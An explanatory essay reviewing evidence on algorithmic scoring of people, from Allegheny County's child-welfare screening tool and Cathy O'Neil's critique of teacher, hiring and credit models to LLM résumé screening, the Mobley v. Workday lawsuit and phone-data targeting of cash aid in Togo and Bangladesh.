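The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They did not do it by investigating more families or by choosing those with higher scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, and on 6% when it had not. When they had seen a score, the teams also wrote more in their notes about who had custody and what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of a family's history left workers more time to consider the new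 allegation.

Without the scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores. With the scores, the two rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, about 4% of the total, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

In the trial, gaps in harm between groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to narrow, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in how they used their statistical software. Allegheny County's 2023 summary lists the Colorado reduction in hospitalisation gaps as significant.

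A second trial tested scores at a later stage, when supervisors decide which investigations need closer attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised supervisors' access to the scores for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Those children also had fewer new maltreatment referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Referrals may have fallen partly because more of these children were in foster care.

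An investigation can protect a child and also harm the family. In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025) compared children just above and just below a threshold for investigation by default, who should otherwise be alike. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the next two months, but investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail.

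Governments have drawn different conclusions. Oregon stopped using a similar tool, and California abandoned plans for one, partly over fears of racial bias. Several Colorado counties and Los Angeles County have used such tools, and in 2026 a US federal agency published a brief on the opportunities they offer, according to the think tank FREOPP.

### Objections to the tool's design

In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit organisation of statisticians, published an audit of the Allegheny tool's design choices. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* explains that using county mental health services, for example for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, could raise a parent's score. A parent can't undo having used a service, so HRDAG says such inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on families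 and give them no recourse. The US Department of Justice had also become concerned about parents with disabilities.

Using a record of past treatment may help predict whether a child will be removed from home, yet be unfair to the person the record describes. If the tool counts any past use of a service, a mother's score will stay higher after she has recovered. This may also discourage other parents from asking for help, and Eubanks thought that going without help could create the stress that leads to neglect.

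Using the highest score in a household gives large families more chances to reach the high-risk threshold. If each child had an independent 10% chance of a score above 17, a family with four children would have a 34% chance of triggering the high-risk protocol, compared with 10% for a family with one child. Siblings' scores usually resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller.

The audit shows that the design could disadvantage disabled parents, but it does not show how many families the county investigated as a result. HRDAG lists race as a factor in the score, while Rittenhouse and colleagues say that it is not an input. Even if race is not an input, other inputs can act as proxies for it.

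### Why both sides can be right

Most of the later studies measure racial gaps, whereas Eubanks's central complaint is about class. A tool can reduce one kind of inequality and increase the other. Suppose a county receives referrals for 100 Black families, 60 of them poor, and 100 white families, 50 of them poor. Human screeners investigate 50% of the Black families and 40% of the white families, regardless of income. A tool would investigate 60% of the poor families and 30% of the better-off families, regardless of race. Using the tool would narrow the racial gap in investigation rates from 10 percentage points to 8, but widen the gap between poor and better-off families from about 1 point to 30.

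| Share investigated | Human screeners | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black families | 50% | 48% |
| White families | 40% | 45% |
| Poor families | 45% | 60% |
| Better-off families | 44% | 30% |

The racial gap falls from ten points to three, but the income gap grows from about one point to 30. Someone who evaluated only the racial gap would consider this a success.

The Colorado trial suggests that something like this could happen. Without the tool, teams investigated children whose families received food stamps about as often as other children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills calculated that if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more low-income and Hispanic children than the teams did on their own. They estimated that this would not have protected those children better than teams with access to the scores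 did.

The Colorado teams prevented this by using the score as one piece of information among several. Allegheny's staff have less freedom, because the county investigates high-scoring families unless a supervisor objects. This default rule seems to have done the most to narrow the racial gap, but by limiting staff's freedom it may also give the most weight to poor families' longer records. Allegheny's tool also draws on a wider range of public records than Colorado's, which could make the effect larger.

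Investigating poor families more often may be justified. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty itself increases maltreatment, so poor children may be at greater risk on average. But if the cause is a lack of money, giving families money may do more good than investigating them. Participants in discussion groups about the Allegheny tool suggested giving families the money spent on the tool. Eubanks proposes funding public services well enough that officials no longer need to ration them, which no improvement to the tool could achieve.

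### What remains untested

The main study of Allegheny's tool compares Black and white families but doesn't compare poor families with better-off ones. Because the warehouse contains benefit records, researchers could use the same before-and-after method to test whether the tool changed how often the county investigated families on benefits. They could also study race and income together, because the tool may affect poor Black families differently from poor white ones.

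Testing whether the scores exaggerate the risk in heavily recorded families would require data from outside the agency, such as records of injuries treated in hospital. If children with a score of 18 were injured less often when their parents had used many public services than when they had used few, that would suggest the tool was treating the use of services as a danger in itself. If the injury rates were equal, Eubanks's objection would be weaker, at least for families someone had reported.

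No study of referrals can test the rest of her objection, because families whom nobody reports do not appear in the data. These studies also don't measure whether parents avoid public clinics for fear of being scored. The main study's data end in September 2019, about two months after the county introduced the third version of the tool, so it provides little evidence of how that version affects families. The Stanford evaluation covers October 2019 to March 2021, but the pandemic began during that period and made the tool's effects harder to isolate.

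## What did Cathy O'Neil argue, and how well does it hold?

Cathy O'Neil drew on her own work in the data industry for *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), whereas Eubanks began with the families whom officials had scored. A mathematician, O'Neil left a university post for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, saw the 2008 financial crash from there, and later worked as a data scientist at an e-commerce company. She argues that institutions now use similar models to judge teachers, job applicants, borrowers and prisoners, and that these models mostly hurt the poor. For example, a fast-food chain leaves much of the sorting of job applicants to software, while an expensive law firm interviews its applicants.

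### The three marks

O'Neil calls a model a "weapon of math destruction" if it has three features: opacity, scale and damage. A model is opaque if the people it scores can't see how it works or don't know it exists. It has scale if it affects many people or could grow to do so. It does damage if it works against the interests of the people it scores.

O'Neil applies these marks loosely, including some models that are not yet widespread. She answers the objection that a model may help some people by saying that what matters is "that so many suffer". Her definition of damage therefore doesn't require comparing a model with whatever it replaced. A review by Collins (2017), *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, lists the third mark as unfairness instead of damage. That is a different test, since a lender can judge an applicant fairly and still harm her by refusing her.

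O'Neil's example of good practice is baseball, where teams' statisticians use balls, strikes and hits, which are part of the game they want to predict, and learn from the next day's results where they went wrong. People who build harmful models, she writes, routinely lack data on the behaviour they care about, so they substitute proxies such as a postcode or a way of speaking. They also never learn of some mistakes. If a basketball team passes over a player who becomes a star elsewhere, its analysts can fix their model, but a supermarket that rejects a good worker won't hear how she did in her next job.

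This is the selective labels problem, and employers have a commercial reason to leave it unsolved. A basketball player may be worth millions to a team, but an employer who turns down a good applicant for a minimum-wage job can easily hire someone else. Human judgment has the same problem, because a manager who rejects a good applicant after an interview doesn't find out about the mistake either. A company that uses software can at least interview some of the people its model would reject. Proxies aren't always bad. O'Neil praises the smoke alarm, which relies on a single variable that correlates strongly with fire.

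### Value-added scores for teachers

In 2009 Washington, D.C., adopted a plan to identify and remove low-performing teachers. At the end of the 2010–11 school year, the district fired 206 of them for low scores. One was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whose principal and pupils' parents thought highly of her. Half of her evaluation came from a value-added score, which estimates how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. In its simplest form,

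value-added = average of (pupil's actual score − pupil's predicted score)

The prediction comes from the pupil's earlier results and background. O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher by 25 or 30 pupils.

An invented example shows how far this is true. Suppose factors unrelated to the teacher make pupils' results vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 12 points, and teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 25 pupils, the standard error of a teacher's score is 12/√25, or 2.4 points. The formula used for loan applicants then gives a reliability of 3²/(3² + 2.4²), or 0.61.

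If the district fired the 5% of teachers with the lowest scores, about half of those fired would not truly be among the worst 5%. But only about one in eight would be outside the worst fifth. Using three years of classes would raise the scores' reliability to 0.82. Scores like these are too noisy to justify firing a particular teacher on one year's results, but they do contain information.

Wysocki also suspected that her pupils' earlier scores had been inflated, a problem that a bigger class would not have solved. Many of the pupils came from a school where 29% had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district average, yet many in her class struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later reported a high number of erased answers at 41 of the district's schools, including that one, which suggested that staff had corrected the tests. If someone had added 10 points to the earlier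 scores of ten of her 25 pupils, and the predictions had risen by as much, her value-added score would have dropped by 4 points. A district official called the erasures "suggestive" but said the evidence was inconclusive, and the firing stood. Wysocki found a job in a richer district within days.

O'Neil writes that the district never learned whether it had fired the right people. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) later examined how test results in Washington's schools changed when teachers left. After low-rated teachers left, results improved on average by 0.21 standard deviations in maths and 0.14 in reading. This is evidence that the ratings identified some weak teachers. But the study measured improvement by test scores, which the ratings also used, and the average could have risen even if some good teachers were fired.

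In Houston, teachers challenged a similar system in court. SAS, the company that calculated their scores, treated its code and data as trade secrets. The school district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not replicate them, according to the legal research service Midpage. In May 2017 a federal judge let the case continue because, without this information, teachers might be unable to protect themselves against a mistaken dismissal. The judge rejected a separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for firing anyone.

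The education researcher Amrein-Beardsley notes that earlier federal rulings had upheld dismissals based on value-added scores. In Houston, the complaint about the scores' opacity succeeded, although the complaint about their accuracy failed. The district settled that October, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop firing teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores, Education Week (2017) reports.

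### Personality tests and credit checks

Kyle Behm took time off college for mental health treatment and later applied for a part-time job at a supermarket. He had to take a personality test and did not get an interview, as 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm* recounts. He only learned that the test was the reason because a friend told him. Other companies that used the same test rejected him too.

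Behm's experience shows how hard it is to challenge a score, but not whether such tests choose good workers. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examines a US retail chain that introduced a computerised personality test in 1,363 stores. Employees hired using the test stayed about 10% longer. The share of minority workers among new employees hardly changed, although minority applicants scored lower on average. This suggests that managers' informal judgments had already put minority applicants at a similar disadvantage. The study did not examine applicants with mental illness, so it can't show whether the test was fair to people like Behm.

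O'Neil describes a downward spiral caused by employers' credit checks. Someone loses a job, falls behind on bills and gets a lower credit score, which puts off employers and prolongs the unemployment. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a bad credit report keeps people out of work. US credit bureaus delete one type of bankruptcy from people's reports after seven years and another after ten, so the researchers could compare people whose reports had just improved with people whose reports had not.

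Deleting the bankruptcy raised credit scores and led to more borrowing, but had no detectable effect on employment or earnings. The spiral therefore does not seem common among these people. However, the result is an average for people whose bankruptcies were already years old, so it could hide harm to someone who has just lost a job and applies mainly to employers that check credit.

### Ten employers and one screen

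Before employers adopted the same tests, their biases varied, so someone like Behm might eventually have found one who would hire him. O'Neil argues that a widely used test removes this chance. Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture."

If ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 30% of the time, her chance of being rejected by all ten depends on how similar their mistakes are.

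| How the employers make mistakes | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million |
| With a shared prejudice | 7% |
| With one shared system | 30% |

In the middle row, a fifth of the applicants have a gap in their work history, and each employer rejects 90% of them but only 15% of everyone else, which still averages 30%. Real employers do share prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. A shared algorithm usually replaces hiring that is closer to the middle row than to the top one, so using six in a million as the baseline exaggerates what applicants lose.

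In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. For one shared system in this example, the ratio is about 50,000. In their experiments, models that shared training data were more likely to fail the same people. Two companies' products can therefore reject the same applicants if both learned from the same past cases.

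The table also assumes that employers will hire everyone they consider good enough. Hedden and Raghavan point out that with a fixed number of jobs, one shared algorithm leaves no more people without work than many separate ones do. If 1,000 equally qualified people apply for 700 jobs and all employers use the same ranking, the bottom 300 get no job. If ten employers used independent systems, many people would get several offers and could accept only one. Each employer would therefore have to make more offers than it had jobs, but could still fill them while rejecting 88.7% of applicants. An applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten would be 0.887¹⁰, or about 30%, so about 300 people would still get no job.

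A shared algorithm may still reject the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is a strong objection. They argue that a good algorithm considers new qualifications and recent work, and that accurate separate systems would also keep rejecting the weakest candidates. Their answer is less persuasive for someone whose low score comes from a past illness, because new qualifications won't remove it from their history.

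The number of loans is less fixed than the number of jobs. If every lender used the same credit score and cutoff, people whom the score wrongly rated too low would lose access to loans, without anyone else necessarily gaining. The argument about scale is therefore stronger for credit, and for benefits that everyone eligible can claim, than for jobs.

Monoculture can also make hiring less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that hire one person each, one after the other. Each firm can use its own ranking of candidates or a more accurate shared one. Both may sensibly choose the shared ranking and yet hire worse people overall than if they had used their own, because the second firm repeats any mistake in the shared ranking.

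Hedden and Raghavan report that the loss is limited, since the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when they choose their tools freely. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. But these results concern total welfare, which can be high even if the same few people always lose.

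The worry about models that never learn has better support. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it and never collect the evidence that she was good. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality. The simulated people failed to identify the better option more often when they all shared the same information than when separate groups learned from their own experience.

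One remedy is to raise the scores of the candidates the employer is most uncertain about, whereas a strict lender would penalize applicants with thin files. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which an algorithm of this sort chose a more diverse group than algorithms that picked only the people with the highest predicted quality.

### Screens that use language models

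Hiring software can now use large language models to read résumés, and products with different names may run on the same model. Even different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially similar, so as models improve, an applicant rejected by one may not have a better chance with another.

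In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower than equally qualified white men. The researchers estimated these differences could change someone's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

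Employers show gaps of a similar size. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The comparison is only rough because this study counted real replies, while the other simulated scores.

Language models can also favour résumés that they wrote themselves, a bias with no human equivalent. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Writing style here acts as a proxy for which software an applicant used. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the size of each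 effect may have changed.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may decide how far the law recognises harm from a widely used hiring screen. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). The court has let him argue that Workday is liable as the employers' agent. According to the law firm Seyfarth's review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), this could greatly expand the liability of companies that sell hiring software.

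In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim of age discrimination. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that the court saw the use of Workday's recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single alleged policy. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

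More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject proposed nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

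The point about different features and settings amounts to denying monoculture, because employers that configure their tools differently need not make the same mistakes. The point about missing evidence shows how opacity can make the other two charges harder to prove. An applicant sees only a rejection or silence, so she can't tell whether the software scored her, let alone whether it scored her wrongly.

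Workday adds that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, since rejection and silence are common however an employer screens applicants. A better test would compare how often similar older and younger applicants succeeded at each set of employers. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

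### Are people any better?

O'Neil concedes that software for predicting reoffending is an improvement "by many measures", partly because it makes sentences more consistent. Her critics can also point out that nobody can inspect a judge's or recruiter's reasoning the way they can inspect a formula, and that several studies have found that algorithms make better choices than people.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared a model with New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Under the law there, judges are supposed to consider the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have returned to court, so the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others.

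Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The model can pick 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. The researchers know how the remaining 800 behaved and can compare them with the 800 whom the strict judge released. By this test, the model chose better than the judges.

In a broader simulation, the researchers estimated that the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. It could do so while narrowing racial disparities. But the researchers had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from the behavior of released defendants with similar records. Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence.

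Judges also do not always follow a model. Kentucky required judges to consult a simpler risk score, but *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that releases rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a technology company that was hiring software engineers. The experiment randomly assigned applicants whom a model rated highly to either an automatic interview or the usual assessment by human screeners. Candidates whom the model favored but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer. They more often came from less prestigious universities or lacked a personal referral.

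The model learned from the company's past decisions but improved on them. Cowgill argues that screeners were inconsistent, so some unusual candidates had got interviews by luck and shown what they could do. The study covers one employer and one highly skilled job. Applicants with low scores were not part of the experiment, so it can't show how many good people the model would have missed, which is the error that most concerns O'Neil.

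More recently, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the new employees were still there after a month. Here the software gathered evidence about applicants instead of ruling them out based on existing records.

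### Which marks does the evidence support?

O'Neil's criticism of opacity has the firmest support. A recruiter's reasons may be as hidden as the workings of an algorithm, but a vendor can disclose its formula and an employer can tell applicants that software scored them. Withholding this information is a choice, and it makes mistakes harder to correct, even in an accurate system.

The evidence that scale makes harm worse is strongest where a shared mistake removes an opportunity that nobody else receives, as in credit, and weaker for hiring. Scale can also help. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect in a single algorithm than in many, and a correction to a shared system would reach everyone it scores.

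Of O'Neil's marks of a harmful model, damage depends most on what the model is compared with. The bail and résumé studies suggest that leaving decisions to human judgment can also hurt people, including some whom a model would have released or interviewed. This undermines O'Neil's practice of counting a model's victims without asking who would lose out under the system it replaced. But it doesn't address her complaint on behalf of people like Wysocki, who needed a way to challenge her own score even if the scores were right on average.

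## Would collecting more data about excluded people help?

Kyle Behm would have been better off if the supermarket had known less about him. Lenders, by contrast, know too little about someone with a thin credit file, and an obvious remedy is to show them more, such as her rent payments, bank transactions or phone records. The same idea appeals to governments that want to help poor people but don't know who they are.

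### Rent, bank and browsing records

Rent is the best-known candidate for additional credit data. In 2023 Black Americans lived in 19% of rented homes but 8% of owner-occupied ones, according to Tucker, so a credit file that includes mortgages and omits rent leaves out more about them. The invented loan formula put the risk at 19% for the tenant with a year-old credit card and ten years of rent paid on time, and she was refused. If the bank counted her rent as credit history, her risk would fall to 10% and she would get the loan. But if she had paid late once in the past two years, her risk would be 18% and she would still be refused. With two late payments it would be 26%, higher than it was without the rent data.

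Tenants in the US can already have their rent reported, but few lenders see the payments. RealPage, a property software company, charges tenants $5 a month for the service. Small landlords may find it too much trouble to set up. Credit bureaus don't have to include the payments, and lenders don't have to consider them. Forcing landlords to report could push up rents. Tucker adds that nobody knows how much rent data would improve credit scores or narrow racial gaps. New records don't always help. When Blattner and Nelson added payday loans to their models, the racial gap in accuracy did not narrow.

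There is better evidence that other kinds of records improve predictions overall. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that sent goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay. Customers who ignored three reminders were counted as in default. The shop could see ten simple facts about each visitor, such as their device type, their email provider and whether they had arrived through an advert. It also bought a credit bureau score.

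| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score | 0.683 |
| Ten facts from the website visit | 0.696 |
| Both | 0.736 |

Customers with their name in their email address were 30% less likely to default than those without. The gap in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the gap between people at the median and the 80th percentile of credit scores.

About 6% of the purchases came from people with too little credit history for a score, and the website data predicted default as well for them as for people with scores. This is encouraging, but these were people in a rich country who were buying furniture online for more than €100. They had also passed a basic check for fraud and bankruptcy, and the shop let people pay later only if it estimated their risk of default at 10% or less. The study therefore can't show how well the method works for people whom the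 shop turned away. Berg and colleagues also warn against assuming that the result would hold in developing countries.

Bank account records may be even more informative. Berg and colleagues cite two German studies in which a bank's own knowledge of its customers raised the AUC by 8.8 to 11.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for the website data. A lender that asked applicants for bank statements might get some of that benefit, but not for people who live on cash.

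Website data are a flawed measure of trustworthiness. Owning an iPhone largely reflects income, and a woman who keeps her name out of her email address may be hiding from a violent partner. Berg and colleagues also point out that people could change their behaviour once they know what lenders look at. Creating a new email address is easy, but changing some of the other signals would require buying a different phone or shopping differently.

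### Who gains from a better prediction?

When the furniture shop began to use website data, defaults fell, but the share of customers allowed to pay later stayed about the same. People with low credit scores and good website data gained access to credit, while people with middling scores and poor website data lost it.

More information usually changes who is accepted, because it separates people who used to look alike. Suppose a lender estimates that 100 applicants each have a 10% risk of default, and new data show that half have a 4% risk and half a 16% risk. If the lender's limit is 8%, it will go from refusing all 100 to accepting 50. If its limit is 15%, it will go from accepting all 100 to refusing 50.

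A better model can separate people in the same way without any new data. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible reasons why Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. A flexible model might find a more accurate link between a borrower's finances and default. It might also combine permitted facts to infer something the lender is not allowed to use, such as race.

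Fuster and colleagues also estimated how lenders would respond. In a column for VoxEU, they explain that they expect machine learning to increase mortgage approvals in every group, but that average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. An audit that counted only approvals would not detect any such increase in rates.

### Finding poor people by phone in Togo

Togo's government launched a cash payment programme called Novissi in April 2020, when COVID-19 restrictions stopped many people from working. It had no register of household incomes, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. But it had a recent voter list that included occupations, so it first paid informal workers, such as street vendors and hairdressers, around the capital.

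The government then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped to design the expansion and evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed 8,915 phone users in those cantons and estimated how poor each one was. With permission, they matched the answers to phone company records of calls, texts, locations, mobile data and mobile money. They trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of phone use and used it to score everyone else on the network. The programme had enough money for the poorest 29% of those who registered.

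The researchers compared this method with others by exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that each method misses. A proxy means test, the usual method where incomes are unknown, estimates a household's spending from facts such as its size and possessions.

| Way of choosing recipients | Missed in the rural programme | Missed in a simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
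| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupation (farming) | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test | not compared | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

Of 1,000 rural phone users, 290 would be among the poorest 29%. Selecting people by phone records would reach 136 of those 290, selecting by prefecture would reach 113, and a lottery would reach about 87. Phone records were therefore clearly better than Togo's other options at the time, though they still missed more than half of the poorest group. A proxy means test would probably have done better, but it would have required a national register that Togo had neither the time nor the money to create during the pandemic.

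About three quarters of the rural survey's respondents were below the international poverty line, so payments that missed the poorest people did not usually go to rich ones. The rural figures also depend on an imperfect measure of who was truly poor. The researchers couldn't measure spending by phone, so they used a proxy means test, which explains only about half of the variation in spending.

### People without phones

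The rural comparison included only people with phones, but in 2018 and 2019 only 33% of rural women had one, compared with 71% of rural men. Aiken and colleagues found that the phone method was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they tested this only on heads of households with phone records. If poor rural women and men own phones at these rates, and the model identifies 47% of the poor phone owners of each sex, it would reach 16% of poor rural women and 33% of poor rural men. A test of phone owners alone would not show this gap.

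The real gap was probably smaller, because phone ownership was growing and several people could register from one phone if each had a SIM card and a voter card. But a new SIM card had no history. About 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent activity, so the model could not score them.

The phone was also the only way to apply and get paid, so people without access to one would have missed out no matter how the government chose recipients. Applicants had to answer five questions on a basic text menu. Of the 245,454 people who tried, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts.

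Phone data also go out of date quickly. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, they lost almost all the accuracy they had gained by using phone data instead of choosing people by area. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

### When are phone records worth using?

Some of the same researchers have since tested the method in a southern district of Bangladesh, where the charity GiveDirectly was giving 22,000 households about $300 each. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the poorest 21% of households there. Phone records identified 32% of these households, a proxy means test identified 52%, and meetings at which residents ranked their neighbours identified 26%. Random selection would have identified 21%. The region was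 small and fairly uniformly poor, which makes any method less accurate.

About 4% of the surveyed households had no phone. On average they were no poorer than the rest, so lacking a phone was a weak indicator of need in this district. The researchers ranked every household without usable phone records last, which in practice meant refusing them help.

Phone records are cheap, however, because a phone model can score one more household at almost no cost, while a proxy means test requires a visit to every household. Aiken and colleagues compared the two methods for programmes with a budget of about $5 million, deducting the cost of finding recipients from the money available to give out.

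| | Bangladesh, phone records | Bangladesh, proxy means test | Togo, phone records | Togo, proxy means test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per recipient | $236 | $229 | $82 | $78 |
| Benefit, as a share of perfect targeting | 45% | 59% | 68% | 66% |

The proxy means test was better in Bangladesh, where a visit cost only $1.25. Phone records were slightly better in Togo, where the programme had to assess twice as many households and the researchers assumed that each visit would cost $4. But the Togo figures leave out households without phone records, which makes the phone method look better than it otherwise would. The researchers estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those that assess many people and have little to give each person.

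Phone records are also limited in what they measure. The residents' meetings in Bangladesh were more likely to choose widows and widowers than other households with the same spending, but the phone model was not. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* describes research in four countries which found that call and text records reflect lasting wealth better than changes in hunger or mental health. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Novissi. Recipients reported better food security and mental health, but estimates from their phone records did not show similar benefits. A phone model may therefore identify someone as usually poor without detecting that she lost her income last month.

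### What else can companies do with the data?

Data that make poor people visible to a lender or a charity also make them visible to companies that want to exploit them. Madden and colleagues cite a US Senate committee report on data brokers that sold lists of financially vulnerable people under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It". Marketers can use such lists to find customers for payday loans and dubious debt relief.

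Madden and colleagues surveyed 3,000 American adults in late 2015, with extra interviews in poorer households. Among smartphone owners who used the internet, 63% of those with household incomes below $20,000 went online mostly by phone, compared with 21% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Phones can reveal where people go, and many apps collect more data than they need. Poorer social media users were more worried about data collection but did less to limit it.

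| Social media users who | Income under $20,000 | Income of $20,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Have limited who can see their posts | 65% | 79% |
| Have avoided discussing sensitive matters online | 52% | 63% |
| Have blocked cookies or asked for a warning | 47% | 58% |
| Are very concerned about not knowing what companies collect | 52% | 37% |

These answers show that poorer people are more exposed, but not how often this harms them. Age and education may explain part of the difference.

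New data can also put people at a disadvantage because of who they know. Some recruitment software analyses applicants' online contacts to judge their "social capital". Since people tend to know others from the same neighbourhoods, schools and workplaces, someone whose friends are poor could score badly however well she would do the job. But a lack of connections can help someone when the data is used to allocate aid. The phone model in Bangladesh was used to choose who should get cash payments, so it was more likely to select households with fewer social connections.

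Governments can also pass the data on. Madden and colleagues describe US benefit offices and police forces exchanging records, and cite research suggesting that fear of monitoring keeps some poor people away from services and banks. If so, collecting more data could leave some people with even fewer records.

Withholding data can hurt people as well. Many US cities and states have barred employers from asking about criminal convictions on job application forms. The lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* summarise a 2018 study by Agan and Starr, in which these bans helped applicants with convictions but hurt Black applicants as a group. An employer who can't ask about convictions may guess from an applicant's race, so a Black man with no convictions loses the chance to show that he has none.

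Deleting old defaults from credit files can cause a similar problem. It helps people who had defaulted to borrow, but according to *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, the effect on everyone else depends on how lenders react. Lenders who can no longer tell past defaulters from other borrowers may become stricter with both.

### When does it help to be predicted?

Tucker gives two examples of government systems that people are better off escaping. US immigration authorities use software from the company Palantir to find undocumented people. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, was using federal housing data to identify citizens in public housing who lived with undocumented people, so that the government could exclude the whole household. Because of such cases, Tucker proposes treating a missing prediction as a harm only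 when the prediction would improve the life of the person it describes.

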